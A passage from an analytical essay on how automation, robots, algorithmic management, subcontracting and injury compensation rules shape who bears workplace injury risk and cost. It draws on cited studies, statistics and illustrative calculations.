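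Better workstations do not prevent strain if managers use the time saved to raise the targets. In a letter to Amazon's chief executive, the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees US labor policy, blamed injuries on the pace of work as well as workstation design. A December 2024 report by the committee's majority staff described an internal Amazon study that put the safe limit at about 1,940 repeated movements in a ten-hour shift. A worker meeting the hourly targets in the table would make at least 2,700 in the same time. Amazon said the committee had relied on outdated documents.

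Extra breaks may reduce output less than employers expect. Traci Galinsky and colleagues (2000) gave data-entry workers at a US tax office five minutes of rest in every hour that had no other break. The workers felt less discomfort and entered as much data as before. The study did not measure injuries, and typing is much lighter work than stocking shelves.

George Mason University's account also recommends rotating workers between tasks. Rotation should help only if the tasks use different muscles, and taking goods out of racks uses much the same muscles as putting them in.

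### Reaching into the machine

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation leaves people with some of the hardest work. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance, and operators have to handle whatever the designers could not foresee. Because the machine does the routine work, operators get less practice, but they need more skill when something goes wrong. Bainbridge also noted that people cannot pay close attention for long to a machine that hardly ever fails.

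Bainbridge wrote mainly about control rooms, but the argument also applies to maintenance. A machine often cannot clear its own jams, so someone has to enter a space that the designers meant to keep empty, usually while production is stopped and a supervisor is waiting.

Deaths involving robots often happen during maintenance. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 such deaths in the national census of fatal injuries. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck or otherwise made contact with the worker. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The records describe the type of maintenance in 17 cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

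The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne had to search by keyword and probably missed some deaths. The 41 deaths found over 26 years average fewer than two a year. The number stayed roughly level while robots became much more common, so the risk per robot probably fell. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists at least five more deaths in robot-related accidents between January 2021 and August 2023, including that of a worker who was lubricating a machine's rollers.

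Maintenance is dangerous with other machines too. Researchers in South Korea examined 359 deaths from jamming or crushing in manufacturing between 2014 and 2018. Of these, 203 happened during repairs, cleaning and other non-routine work, mainly because people worked on equipment without stopping it.

Conveyor belts, not robots, caused the most of these deaths in Korean manufacturing, followed by overhead cranes and forklifts, according to Asia Business Daily's *Half of 'Kkiim' Accidents Occur During Repair and Maintenance... Inadequate Protective Measures*. Employers had not installed protective equipment in 115 of 132 cases that called for it. Kim (2026) reported in *While total workplace deaths hit record low, manufacturing sector fatalities soar 79%* that deaths in Korean manufacturing rose 79 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and that the labor ministry responded by telling employers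 to cut the power during maintenance. That increase covers only three months and includes deaths from all causes.

### A forklift that restarted

A death at a bottled water plant in Washington State shows how a small maintenance task can be fatal. The plant's driverless forklifts steered by lasers and reflectors. If a sensor detected an obstacle, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle, according to Safety+Health's *FACEValue*. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) reports that torn strips of plastic pallet wrap often blocked the sensors.

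In December 2015, a 45-year-old dock coordinator was trying to remove debris from an automated forklift at the plant where he had worked for about a year. The forklift restarted, and its raised forks came down and crushed him. Clearing a blocked sensor could fix the fault and restart the forklift while the worker was still within reach.

Several changes could have broken this chain of events. Better wrapping would have meant fewer stops. The forklift could have required someone to press a restart button from a safe distance, and a mechanical support could have held up the forks. Workers could also have cut the power and locked the switch before reaching in, a procedure called lockout.

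A technician sometimes has to see a machine move to find the fault, so lockout does not solve every problem. In March 2018, a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a robot cell and asked the operator to restart the equipment, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*. The worker watched two full cycles, then stepped in during the third, and a robot came down on the worker's head. Industrial robots have a slow mode for such tests, usually limited to 250 millimeters a second. The technician holds a switch that stops the robot if it is released or squeezed too hard.

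Fences alone are also weak protection against people who go in on purpose. After investigating an early robot-related death in the United States, CDC (1985) judged that the barrier was probably less effective against deliberate entry than accidental entry. A gate that cuts the power when it opens is better, but a worker who clears ten jams a shift may find a way around it. Reducing the number of jams, or letting workers clear them from outside, gives workers less reason to go in.

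Nonfatal injuries are far more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, 85 percent of which involved only medical care or no more than a week off work. About a fifth of the claims came from overexertion and similar strains, such as those from loading parts or lifting robot components. Claims fell by 51 percent over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. But the injury rate for all private employers in the United States also fell by about half in those years, so the drop in claims is weak evidence that the standards helped.

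### Safety rules for robots without fences

Mobile robots injure people in different ways from stationary ones. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers 77 accidents that employers reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while the 23 with mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures.

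The main standards for industrial robots are ISO 10218, revised in 2025, and the related American standard R15.06. Another American standard, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots. Designers following these standards have to assess the risks of the whole installation, including the load, the tools and the people nearby, because a robot that is safe on its own can become dangerous when it carries a blade.

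If there is no fence, one approach is to make the robot slow down or stop before anyone can reach it. A simplified version of the distance it needs is

safe distance = *v*ₚ × (*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ × *t*ᵣ + braking distance + margin for error

where *v*ₚ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*ᵣ is the time the robot takes to react and *t*ₛ is the time it takes to stop. Suppose that a person walks at 1.6 meters a second toward a robot moving at 1.5. If the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4, the distance is 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.25 meters, plus the margin. At 0.5 meters a second, with the same brakes, it falls to about 0.46 meters. A robot in a narrow aisle therefore has to move slowly or stop often, and either one reduces the work it can do.

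The other approach allows contact but limits its force. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes how Germany's aerospace center tested robot arms holding screwdrivers, knives and needles. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply into soft tissue samples. The researchers also tested a mode in which the robot sensed contact and stopped, and in some controlled experiments they used a human arm. These tests measured single impacts in a laboratory, so they cannot show how often people get hurt in factories.

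Cutting the power stops a wheeled robot, but it can make a two-legged humanoid fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. Most earlier robots did not create this problem. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to keep their balance. Until such a standard is in place and tested, the safest option is to keep people well away from humanoids, although that removes much of the benefit of a robot that can share a workplace with people.

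AI makes a robot's movements harder to predict. In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), Michael Bearman opposes making AI responsible for safety. Engineers can instead install a separate, simpler system that slows or stops the robot when a person comes too close, whatever the AI has planned. For a humanoid, that system must also bring the robot into a stable position.

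### When software sets the pace

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pace or monitor work, or to discipline workers. A delivery app may choose a rider's next order, estimate the arrival time and offer fewer jobs to riders who are late. The rider faces the same traffic but has more reason to speed, run a red light or read the phone while riding.

Evidence that gig-work apps cause injuries is mostly correlational. Nicola Christie and Heather Ward (2019) surveyed about 200 British gig drivers and riders. Some 42 percent had been in a collision that damaged their vehicle while working, and 10 percent said that someone had been injured. The survey had no comparison group of riders who worked without an app, so it could not measure how much the software contributed.

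Long hours can also make an app look more dangerous than it is. If riders who feel rushed work 50 hours a week and other riders work 30, the first group will have 67 percent more crashes per rider even if every hour carries the same risk. Pay per delivery also gives riders a reason to hurry, with or without an algorithm. A useful study would record hours, distance, pay and delivery deadlines, then compare crashes before and after the platform changed only the deadlines.

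The same problem affects surveys of warehouse workers. Workers who struggle to keep up report more injuries, but an injury can also make it harder to keep up. Fortune (2023) reported that regulators in Washington State saw a direct connection between Amazon's monitoring and discipline of workers and their muscle and joint disorders. Amazon called the allegations inaccurate and challenged them.

Some of the best causal evidence comes from American trucking, although it concerns a legal requirement rather than an employer's algorithm. Since December 2017, most long-haul trucks have had to use electronic devices that record driving hours, which makes it harder to falsify logs. In *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021), Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller compared carriers that had to start using the devices with large carriers that mostly had them already. Drivers obeyed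 the limits on hours more often, but crashes did not measurably fall, and speeding and other unsafe driving increased at small carriers. Drivers who can no longer hide extra hours may drive faster to cover the same distance.

Monitoring can make driving safer if managers use it for coaching. Jennifer Bell and colleagues (2017) tested in-vehicle monitors on company drivers. Warning lights alone worked no better than no feedback. Drivers who also reviewed videos of their mistakes with a supervisor reduced their risky driving significantly more. The study measured behavior such as hard braking, so it does not prove that coaching prevents injuries.

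Delivery platforms can add time for rain, traffic and slow restaurants, stop penalizing late arrivals, and hold new orders until the rider has stopped. In 2020, after a magazine investigation into riders' accidents in China, the delivery company Meituan promised riders eight extra minutes of flexibility. That should reduce the pressure to speed, unless the app uses the time to assign another order.

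## Who does the dangerous work that remains?

A company that automates part of a dangerous job can hand the rest to a contractor or a temp agency. Official statistics are fairly good at showing which groups of people die at work, but much worse at showing who employed them and on what terms.

### Death rates by ethnicity, birthplace and age

Hispanic workers have the highest fatal injury rate of the large ethnic groups in the United States. The table combines Bureau of Labor Statistics figures with two rates by age from *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*, an EHS Today article on the annual safety report of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions.

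| Group (US, 2024) | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 5,070 | 3.3 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1,229 | 4.3 |
| Hispanic or Latino, born abroad | 842 | No rate given |
| Black | 624 | 3.4 |
| Aged 65 and over | 824 | 9.1 |
| Aged 16 and 17 | 25 | 2.7 |
| Self-employed | 888 | No rate given |

These rates imply that Hispanic workers accounted for about 19 percent of the country's working hours. They suffered 24 percent of deaths on the job and 35 percent of the deaths from falls, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal occupational injuries by worker characteristics and event or exposure*.

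Birthplace seems to explain most of the difference. In 2022 Latino workers had a rate of 4.6 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, and 47 percent of them were born abroad, according to the Center for Economic and Policy Research's *Latino Immigrants Do Many of the Most Dangerous Jobs*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries to Hispanic or Latino workers* counts 792 deaths that year among Latino workers born abroad and 456 among those born in the United States. If both groups worked similar hours, the rate was about 6.2 for those born abroad and 3.2 for those born in the United States, slightly below the 3.7 for all American workers.

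These figures cannot show whether immigrant roofers face a greater risk than native-born roofers, or whether immigrants are just more likely to be roofers. The National Safety Council's *Work Injuries and Illnesses by Race or Ethnic Origin* notes that death rates by ethnicity are not available for specific industries or occupations.

Age affects the death rate more than ethnicity does. Workers aged 65 and over die from work injuries at nearly three times the average rate, partly because they are less likely to survive an injury. Falls caused 27 percent of their deaths, compared with 9 percent among workers aged 25 to 34. The rate for 16- and 17-year-olds doubled between 2022 and 2024, but it is based on so few deaths that a handful more or fewer would change it a lot.

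Figures on contract workers are older and harder to interpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that just under 60 percent of the construction laborers killed in 2015 were contracted workers. Contracting is common in construction, so this figure is weak evidence about risk unless we also know what share of all construction laborers worked under contract.

### The same work on a different payroll

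Washington State's insurance system puts temp-agency workers in separate risk classes, so researchers can compare them with permanent employees who do similar work. *Factors underlying observed injury rate differences between temporary workers and permanent peers* (Foley, 2017) found that agency workers made about twice as many claims for lost work time per full-time worker as permanent employees did between 2011 and 2015. The ratio ranged from 0.82 in warehousing, where temps made fewer claims, to 5.25 in agriculture. Injured temps had earned 20 to 30 percent less than injured permanent workers in matching classes.

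Interviews with 460 injured workers suggest some reasons. Temps rated the hazards around them lower than permanent workers did, but were less prepared for those hazards. More than 40 percent had never received safety training from the company where they worked, compared with about 25 percent of permanent employees. Some temps had also been switched to other duties after they arrived. Most of them said this happened often and that they did not feel able to refuse, and about half said their agency did not know. But Foley interviewed only people who had been hurt, so the answers cannot show how many injuries better training would have prevented.

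Inexperience probably accounts for part of the gap in claims, because temps start new jobs often. In a Canadian study that Foley cites, people in their first month with an employer were four times as likely to miss work because of an injury as people who had been there for more than a year.

The gap has since narrowed. SHARP's *Temporary Worker Injury Claims* (2023), from the same state research program, puts the ratio at 1.66 for 2016 to 2021.

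In construction, the risk rises slightly as work passes from one contractor to another. *Measuring Injuries Along the Subcontracting Chain in the U.S. Construction Industry* (Conner, Purifoy and colleagues, 2024) linked business records to injury reports for about 18,000 construction establishments in 2007, 2012 and 2017. Contractors at the bottom of the chain, who got most of their work from other contractors and did it themselves, had 9 percent more injuries than those at the top, and 11 percent more injuries that kept someone off work. Contractors who worked directly for the owner and passed nothing on were about as safe as those at the top.

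The difference may be larger than this, because small firms underreport injuries more often and the sample leans toward large ones. Part of it may also reflect the type of work, since Conner and colleagues adjust for broad branches of construction that group framing and roofing, for example, with safer trades. They suspect that contractors keep the safer work and hand off the rest, but they cannot rule out poor coordination between firms as the cause.

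Outside workers can make up a smaller share of accident victims than of the workforce. *Data mining of accidents in Spanish underground mines in the period 2003–2021* reports that they were 34 percent of the workforce but only 6 to 15 percent of the victims in three types of accident involving moving objects. They may have spent less time near moving machinery or faced more danger elsewhere in the mine.

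| Workers compared with direct employees or top contractors | Ratio of injury rates |
|---|---|
| Temp-agency workers, Washington State, 2011–2015 | 2.01 |
| Temp-agency workers, Washington State, 2016–2021 | 1.66 |
| Contractors at the bottom of the chain, US construction | 1.09 |
| Outside workers, Spanish mines, moving-object accidents only | 0.12 to 0.35 |

Moving to a staffing firm's payroll can also leave workers financially worse off, even when their work stays the same. *Domestic Outsourcing and Worker Outcomes* (Goos, Salomons and colleagues, 2025) found that workers who moved but kept their duties at the original company had slower wage growth, fewer permanent contracts and much lower pension contributions than similar workers. The study did not cover injuries.

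### How injuries leave a company's records

In the United States, the company that supervises a temp from day to day is supposed to record the temp's injuries. A subcontractor that supervises its own crew records the crew's injuries. But employers are often confused about who should record an injury, and the national survey does not accurately capture temps' injuries, according to *A staffing perspective on barriers to and facilitators of temporary worker safety*.

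Suppose a factory has 80 machine operators, who suffer 2 injuries a year per 100 workers, and 20 maintenance workers, who suffer 10 per 100. Its overall injury rate is 3.6. If it hands maintenance to a contractor, its own rate falls to 2.0 even though just as many people get hurt. If it buys robots in the same year, a researcher who looked only at the factory's records would attribute the 44 percent drop to the robots. Studies that include every employer in an area avoid this mistake.

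Long subcontracting chains also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Resolution for an EU Directive on subcontracting and labour intermediation* (2025) argues that these chains let companies obscure who must comply with safety rules.

A legal change in South Korea tests whether companies use contractors for this reason. From 2017, manufacturers with at least 500 workers at a site were responsible for monitoring the safety of contract workers there. *Outsourcing Workplace Safety* (Ha, 2021) compared sites just above the threshold with sites just below it. The affected sites cut the number of contract workers by 14 to 18 percent and mostly did not hire employees to replace them. Instead, their own production staff worked 2.8 percent longer hours.

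Ha also estimates that deaths fell by 0.09 per 10,000 workers, and by 0.25 per 10,000 contract workers. These estimates are fragile because the 122 affected sites employed roughly 70,000 people, so the first amounts to less than one death a year. The drop in contract work is stronger evidence that companies had been using contractors partly to avoid responsibility for danger. That drop also left some contract workers without a job, and Ha does not track what happened to them. In 2013, contract workers in Korea earned about half as much in wages and benefits as direct employees.

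### Language, legal status and the ability to refuse

Workers can protect themselves by refusing a dangerous task, reporting it or quitting, but all three are harder for someone who badly needs the job. Caste limits the choices of India's sewer cleaners, and poverty limits those of small-scale miners. Language and legal status are often the obstacles for immigrants. A worker who cannot read a warning label may not know about a hazard, and one whose visa is tied to a single employer may have to leave the country after quitting.

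Pia Orrenius and Madeline Zavodny (2009) found in *Do Immigrants Work in Riskier Jobs?* that immigrants in the United States held riskier jobs than native-born workers, and that weaker English and less schooling explained part of the difference. Immigrants who speak little English also get less extra pay for danger, perhaps partly because of the language barrier.

Legal status is harder to study because people without papers avoid officials. Conner and colleagues describe research on tile-setting in Sydney in the 1980s, where extra layers of subcontracting brought lower pay, more undocumented workers and worse safety. Campaigners quoted on Georgetown University's page *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* argue that workers keep quiet about hazards when they fear losing their work permits. This is plausible, though they give no figures. If they are right,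 official injury counts will be least complete for workers with little power to complain.

### Does automation concentrate danger on low-paid people?

The claim that automation concentrates danger can mean either that low-paid workers bear a larger share of the harm or that their own risk rises. The invented factory below has 80 direct employees and 20 lower-paid contract workers, and a machine replaces 40 of the direct employees.

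| | Injuries per 100 direct employees | Injuries per 100 contract workers | Total injuries a year | Contract workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 2 | 5 | 2.6 | 38% |
| After, contract work unchanged | 1 | 5 | 1.4 | 71% |
| After, contract work more dangerous | 1 | 8 | 2.0 | 80% |

In the second row, the contract workers' share of injuries nearly doubles although none of them is worse off, because the machine has protected only other people. In the third row, the machine has made the contract workers' jobs more dangerous, yet total injuries are still lower than at the start. Radiation doses at Fukushima followed the pattern of the second row in the latest year, when contractors' share of the total dose rose while their average dose fell.

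A good test would therefore measure each remaining worker's risk, pay and type of contract before and after the machine arrived, and do the same at similar workplaces without the machine. It would also include contractors' injuries and follow the people who left into their next jobs.

None of the robot studies from the United States, China or the European Union reports all of this. Research on Norway by Umblijs and Østbakken (2025) comes closer, because it separates the people who work with robots from those who maintain them. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reports their finding that doctor-certified sick leave increased when Norwegian manufacturers adopted robots. Muscle and joint problems were concentrated among routine manual workers, and injuries among technical maintenance staff.

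That is evidence that the remaining risk is concentrated, but only partly on low-paid workers. Maintenance technicians are usually skilled, and many earn more than the operators whose machines they repair. Sick leave can also rise for reasons other than injury, such as stress. The American deaths involving robots fit the same pattern, since most happened during maintenance.

However, *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* also describes a South Korean study by Kim (2026), in which robots reduced compensation claims per insured worker. Claims for permanent disability fell the most. In China, older and less-educated workers gained the most.

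The jobs that robots could take over also tend to be badly paid. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores US occupations by how far robots could do their tasks. The average score is 0.23 standard deviations above the mean in the lowest-paid group of occupations and 0.65 below it in the highest-paid. If employers automated wherever they could, low-paid workers would be the first to leave dangerous tasks, and often the first to lose their jobs. But a robot that could do the work may not be worth buying, and low wages give employers a reason to keep people.

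There is good evidence that temps and subcontracted workers in several industries get hurt more often, and some evidence that companies use contracting to avoid responsibility. The evidence that automation itself raises the risk to low-paid workers is much weaker. Where robots have taken over heavy factory work, the evidence mostly suggests that they lower this risk.

### When production moves to another firm or country

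A country can reduce its own workplace injuries by importing goods that are dangerous to make. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them making clothes for Western brands. None of those deaths appeared in the statistics of the countries where the clothes were sold.

Suppose 1,000 factory jobs move abroad, where the rate of serious injuries is 6 a year per 100 workers instead of 2. Injuries at home fall by 20 a year, while injuries abroad rise by 60, or by more if the foreign factory needs more workers for the same output. The overall effect also depends on what the new workers did before, since someone who leaves a small farm or an informal mine may be safer in a factory.

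Trade can also change the risk in the jobs that stay. In *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health*, T. Clay McManus and Georg Schaur (2016) found that competition from China raised injury rates at American manufacturers, especially small ones. A struggling firm may cut spending on safety or speed up the work. Rising exports can cause injuries too. Using Danish records, David Hummels, Jakob Munch and Chong Xiang found that when a firm's exports rose for reasons outside its control, employees worked harder and women had more injuries.

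Robots can bring some production back from abroad. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) found that robots in the United States reduced employment in the parts of Mexico that competed most directly with them. Mexican workers who lost factory jobs were no longer exposed to the hazards of that work, but the study measured jobs, not injuries, so it does not show whether they ended up safer.

### Office workers looking for physical jobs

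If AI replaces office workers, some may look for work that AI cannot do, including dangerous physical work. This could lower pay for the people already doing that work. As a simple model, suppose that 1 million office workers enter a group of physical occupations with 20 million jobs, roughly the size of the group that Yu found to have the worst conditions and lowest AI exposure. If employers hire 1 percent more people for every 2 percent fall in wages, pay has to fall by 10 percent before everyone finds a job.

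A laborer on $40,000 would then earn $36,000. A machine that costs $38,000 a year per worker it replaces would save an employer money at the old wage but not at the new one, so AI in offices could delay the use of robots on building sites. If 100,000 people left nearly risk-free desk jobs to become construction laborers, about 16 of them would die on the job each year at the 2024 rate, and inexperience might make the number higher at first.

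All of this comes from a model with an invented elasticity. Many office workers would retire, retrain or take safer service jobs, and some would lack the strength or licenses for physical work.

Workers displaced by automation do not always push down wages in the jobs they move into. David Autor and David Dorn (2013) studied US areas where computers replaced a lot of routine work between 1980 and 2005. People without a college education moved into service jobs such as cleaning, security and food preparation, but pay in those jobs rose, probably because demand for services also grew.

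Evidence on generative AI is stronger on lost work than on where workers go next. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found that freelancers in writing and image-making lost jobs and income after tools such as ChatGPT appeared. The researchers followed activity in an online marketplace, so they could not see whether anyone left for a warehouse job. Monthly employment figures can likewise show fewer clerks and more laborers, but researchers would need records that follow individuals to tell whether the same people moved between those jobs.

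### Building data centers

AI also creates dangerous work, most visibly in building the data centers that run it. Crews lift heavy equipment, work at height and connect high-voltage power, often on tight deadlines. US injury statistics group data centers with other commercial buildings, so they don't include a separate rate for data centers.

Construction as a whole had 9.2 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2024, according to EHS Today. Falls, slips and trips caused about 38 percent of the deaths, according to Construction Dive. At the overall rate, a project that employed 4,000 people for two and a half years, or 10,000 full-time years of labor, would have about 0.9 expected deaths as a rough estimate. That is close to the number of drivers' deaths that 1,000 driverless trucks might prevent in a year.

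The true rate could be lower, because large contractors usually run these projects, and Conner and colleagues found that larger establishments have fewer injuries for their size. A local building boom could raise it. The same study found 4.5 percent fewer construction injuries for each extra percentage point of unemployment in a state, perhaps because contractors hurry less and employ fewer beginners when work is scarce. If the same crews would otherwise have built warehouses or apartments, AI is responsible only for the difference in risk between the two kinds of project, plus the risk to anyone who would not have worked in construction.

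### Which tasks do workers want to give up?

Nakajima and colleagues use studies of sanitation workers to question the assumption, common among engineers, that nobody wants dull, dirty or dangerous work. In US government data, 57 percent of refuse collectors reported making repetitive movements continually, and only 39 percent felt free to set their own tasks and priorities. But collectors valued the variety of the work, the company of their crew and conversations with people on the route.

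Automated side-loading trucks make waste collection safer but take away much of what collectors liked about the job, because the driver works alone. The cameras and sensors that prevent collisions can also let managers watch the driver. A city could keep some variety in the job by rotating drivers through other work, such as inspecting equipment or helping residents sort their waste.

Workers may also want changes that robots can't make. In a study of waste pickers in Bogotá and Durban, 80 percent reported repeated harassment in public and 97 percent called social exclusion a significant problem. A sorting machine would solve neither problem and could take away their income.

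Pay and job security shape people's answers too. Dock work is dangerous, but tens of thousands of dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024, with protection from automation as one of their main demands. A dockworker who would be glad not to stand under a crane may still oppose a remote-controlled one if it means losing a well-paid job.

Asking workers about individual tasks gives more useful answers than asking whether they want their job automated. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Yijia Shao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about their tasks, and they welcomed automation for about 46 percent of them. The survey covered tasks that people can do on a computer. A similar survey of roofers, loggers or sewer cleaners would have to ask separately about the danger, the pay and what the worker would do instead, because workers may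 want a machine to take over a task only if they keep their job.

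## Who pays for injuries, and does that change what is automated?

An employer deciding whether to replace a worker with a machine counts only the share of injury costs it pays, which is *s* in the decision rule described earlier. Insurance law, lawsuits and penalties all affect *s*, so they can also affect which dangerous tasks employers automate.

### The bill for one injury

Suppose a robot crushes a packer's hand in an American factory. Whoever was at fault, the factory's workers' compensation insurer pays her medical bills and, after a waiting period of three to seven days, usually replaces half to two-thirds of her pay. It doesn't cover her lost pension contributions or the housework her family now does for her. If the insurer disputes the claim, her own health insurance may end up paying the hospital. If she can never work again, she may qualify for federal disability benefits. The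 factory loses output, trains a replacement and may pay higher premiums later. The robot's maker pays nothing unless someone sues it.

Leigh and Marcin, in *Workers' Compensation Benefits and Shifting Costs for Occupational Injury and Illness*, estimate how the costs of work injuries and illnesses in the United States were divided in 2007. Those costs totaled about $250 billion in medical care, lost earnings and benefits, and lost work at home. The last column applies the same division to a hypothetical $500,000 injury.

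| Who pays | Share of US total, 2007 | Part of a $500,000 injury |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and their families | 50% | $250,000 |
| Workers' compensation | 21% | $104,000 |
| Private health insurance | 13% | $66,000 |
| Federal government | 11% | $54,000 |
| State and local governments | 5% | $27,000 |

Leigh and Marcin relied on assumptions instead of following individual bills. For example, they assumed that other payers split the uncompensated medical costs in the same proportions as American health spending in general. Their total also includes diseases, which compensation insurers seldom pay for, so the packer's insurer would probably cover more than 21 percent of her costs.

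That applies only if she files a claim. Dorman and Boden's paper for the Economic Policy Institute reports that between half and three-fourths of injured workers who are eligible for cash benefits receive them. Besides fear of retaliation, one reason is that some workers do not know they are entitled to benefits, according to a government report described by the Center for Public Integrity.

The true value of *s* could be higher or lower than 21 percent. Employers also bear lost output, part of the cost of health insurance and any extra pay for danger, which raise their share. But the $250 billion excludes the value of pain and of life itself, and including those would lower the share. This omission matters most for deaths. In 2007 the average death claim cost compensation insurers about $281,500, or roughly 3 percent of the value of a statistical life (VSL), while a permanent total disability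 cost them about $976,000. Insurance therefore gives employers a stronger financial reason to prevent disabling injuries than to prevent deaths.

### Suing the employer or the machine's maker

The packer usually cannot sue her employer. Under the workers' compensation laws that most American states adopted in the 1910s, workers give up the right to sue for negligence in exchange for benefits they can get without proving fault. They can still sue in some cases, such as when an employer harms them deliberately. Texas lets private employers go without the insurance, but their workers can then sue them.

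The bar on suing employers does not protect the company that made the machine. In 1979 a parts-retrieval robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, and in 1983 a jury ordered its maker to pay his family $10 million. That is about 35 times the average workers' compensation payment for a death in 2007, even before adjusting for inflation. To win such a case, the family generally has to show that a defect in the design, manufacture or warnings caused the injury. The maker may argue that the employer removed a guard or skipped the training.

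If the packer wins, the compensation insurer can usually reclaim what it has paid her. Suppose the maker settles for $600,000, of which her lawyer takes a third and the insurer recovers $104,000. She keeps $296,000. The maker has paid the whole settlement, and the employer's claims record may even improve. An employer who expects this has less reason to guard the robot properly.

Product liability also affects the price of machines. The family of a worker who falls off a roof may have nobody to sue, but if a roofing robot knocks the worker off, they can sue its maker. The maker will add the expected cost of such claims to the robot's price, which could make the robot look too expensive even if it prevented more deaths than it caused.

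Contractors and informal workers often fall outside this system. Self-employed people usually have no workers' compensation unless they buy it themselves. They can sue a client, but must prove negligence. A temp is normally covered by the staffing agency's policy, so an injury at a factory raises the agency's premium rather than the factory's. An informal worker may have neither an insurer nor an employer with money, in which case the family bears nearly all of the loss.

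### Premiums that rise with claims

Insurers can make employers pay more of the cost by basing each firm's premium on its own claims, which is called experience rating. In simplified form,

premium = payroll × industry rate × [1 + *Z* × (actual claims − expected claims) ÷ expected claims]

*Z* runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for large firms, because their claims records are a better guide to their true risk. Suppose a machine prevents every claim at a firm that pays $60,000 a year in premiums. The firm saves $54,000 a year if *Z* is 0.9, but only $6,000 if *Z* is 0.1, in which case other firms in the industry get most of the benefit. Small contractors, who do much of the most dangerous work, therefore have the weakest incentive to automate.

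*Hedonic Wage Equilibrium* (Kniesner and Leeth, 2010) compares experience rating with safety regulation in a simulated labor market based on the United States in the late 1960s. The simulation uses the competitive model of pay for danger described earlier.

| Simulated policy | Change in serious injuries |
|---|---|
| Average fine of $763 per inspected firm | −0.3% |
| Average fine of $5,492 | −2.3% |
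| Average fine of a little over $30,000 | −14% |
| Benefits raised from 50% to 80% of wages, without experience rating | +0.4% |
| Same increase, with full experience rating | −8% |
| Benefits raised to 150% of wages, with full experience rating | −26% |

Better injury benefits make workers more willing to take dangerous jobs. Injuries rise slightly as a result if firms have little reason to make those jobs safer. Experience rating gives them a reason by tying each firm's insurance premiums to its injury record. Better benefits then make each injury cost the firm more, and this outweighs the effect on workers, so injuries fall.

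The low fines do so little partly because most firms never see an inspector, which reduces the expected cost of the $763 fine to only $76. The simulation also counts only the fines from inspections, whereas real inspectors can order repairs. In Lee and Taylor's study, surprise inspections of this kind cut the estimated death rate by about half.

Critics object more fundamentally to the simulation's assumption of a competitive market, in which workers who dislike a risk can always move to a safer job at a known wage. If unemployment, poor information or unequal power stops them, as Dorman and Boden argue, the simulated wages and injuries may both be wrong. Robots have brought larger safety gains in European countries with strong worker protections, which fits the critics' emphasis on power. But their objection is not an argument against experience rating. If wages carry no premium for danger,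 employers need some other financial reason to prevent injuries, and insurance could provide it.

Field studies support both approaches. Kniesner and Leeth cite work by Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi, who found that compensation benefits reduced deaths by about a third, with the largest effect at big, experience-rated firms. A 2007 research review by Emile Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries and strong evidence that penalties reduce injuries at the firms penalized. The simulation therefore seems to underestimate how well regulation works.

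Experience rating also rewards firms for having fewer claims, even if they don't have fewer injuries. A manager can contest claims, press injured workers to return early or give the dangerous task to a contractor. South Korea may be an extreme case of underreporting. In 2014 its recorded nonfatal injury rate was 0.53 percent, against an average of 2.7 percent among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, yet the country had the highest death rate among them, according to *Mining Hidden Knowledge About Illegal Compensation for Occupational Injury*. Some Korean employers pay for a worker's treatment privately to keep the injury out of the insurance records. Kniesner and Leeth warn of the opposite problem, that generous benefits encourage false claims, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous.

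### South Korea threatens managers with prison

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act makes executives criminally liable when inadequate safety measures lead to a death. They face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea* (2024). Courts can also fine the company up to 5 billion won (about $3.75 million). The law took effect in January 2022 for businesses with 50 or more employees and two years later for smaller ones. Private businesses with fewer than five full-time employees are exempt, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act*.

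In the earlier example, a worker earned $50,000 and faced a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death. The employer would have bought the machine only if injury costs exceeded $8,000 a year. The table shows how much that risk would cost the employer under different rules.

| What the employer pays for each death | Expected yearly cost per worker |
|---|---|
| Average US compensation benefits, *Z* = 0.1 | $28 |
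| Average US compensation benefits, *Z* = 1 | $282 |
| Maximum Korean fine on the company, imposed every time | $3,750 |
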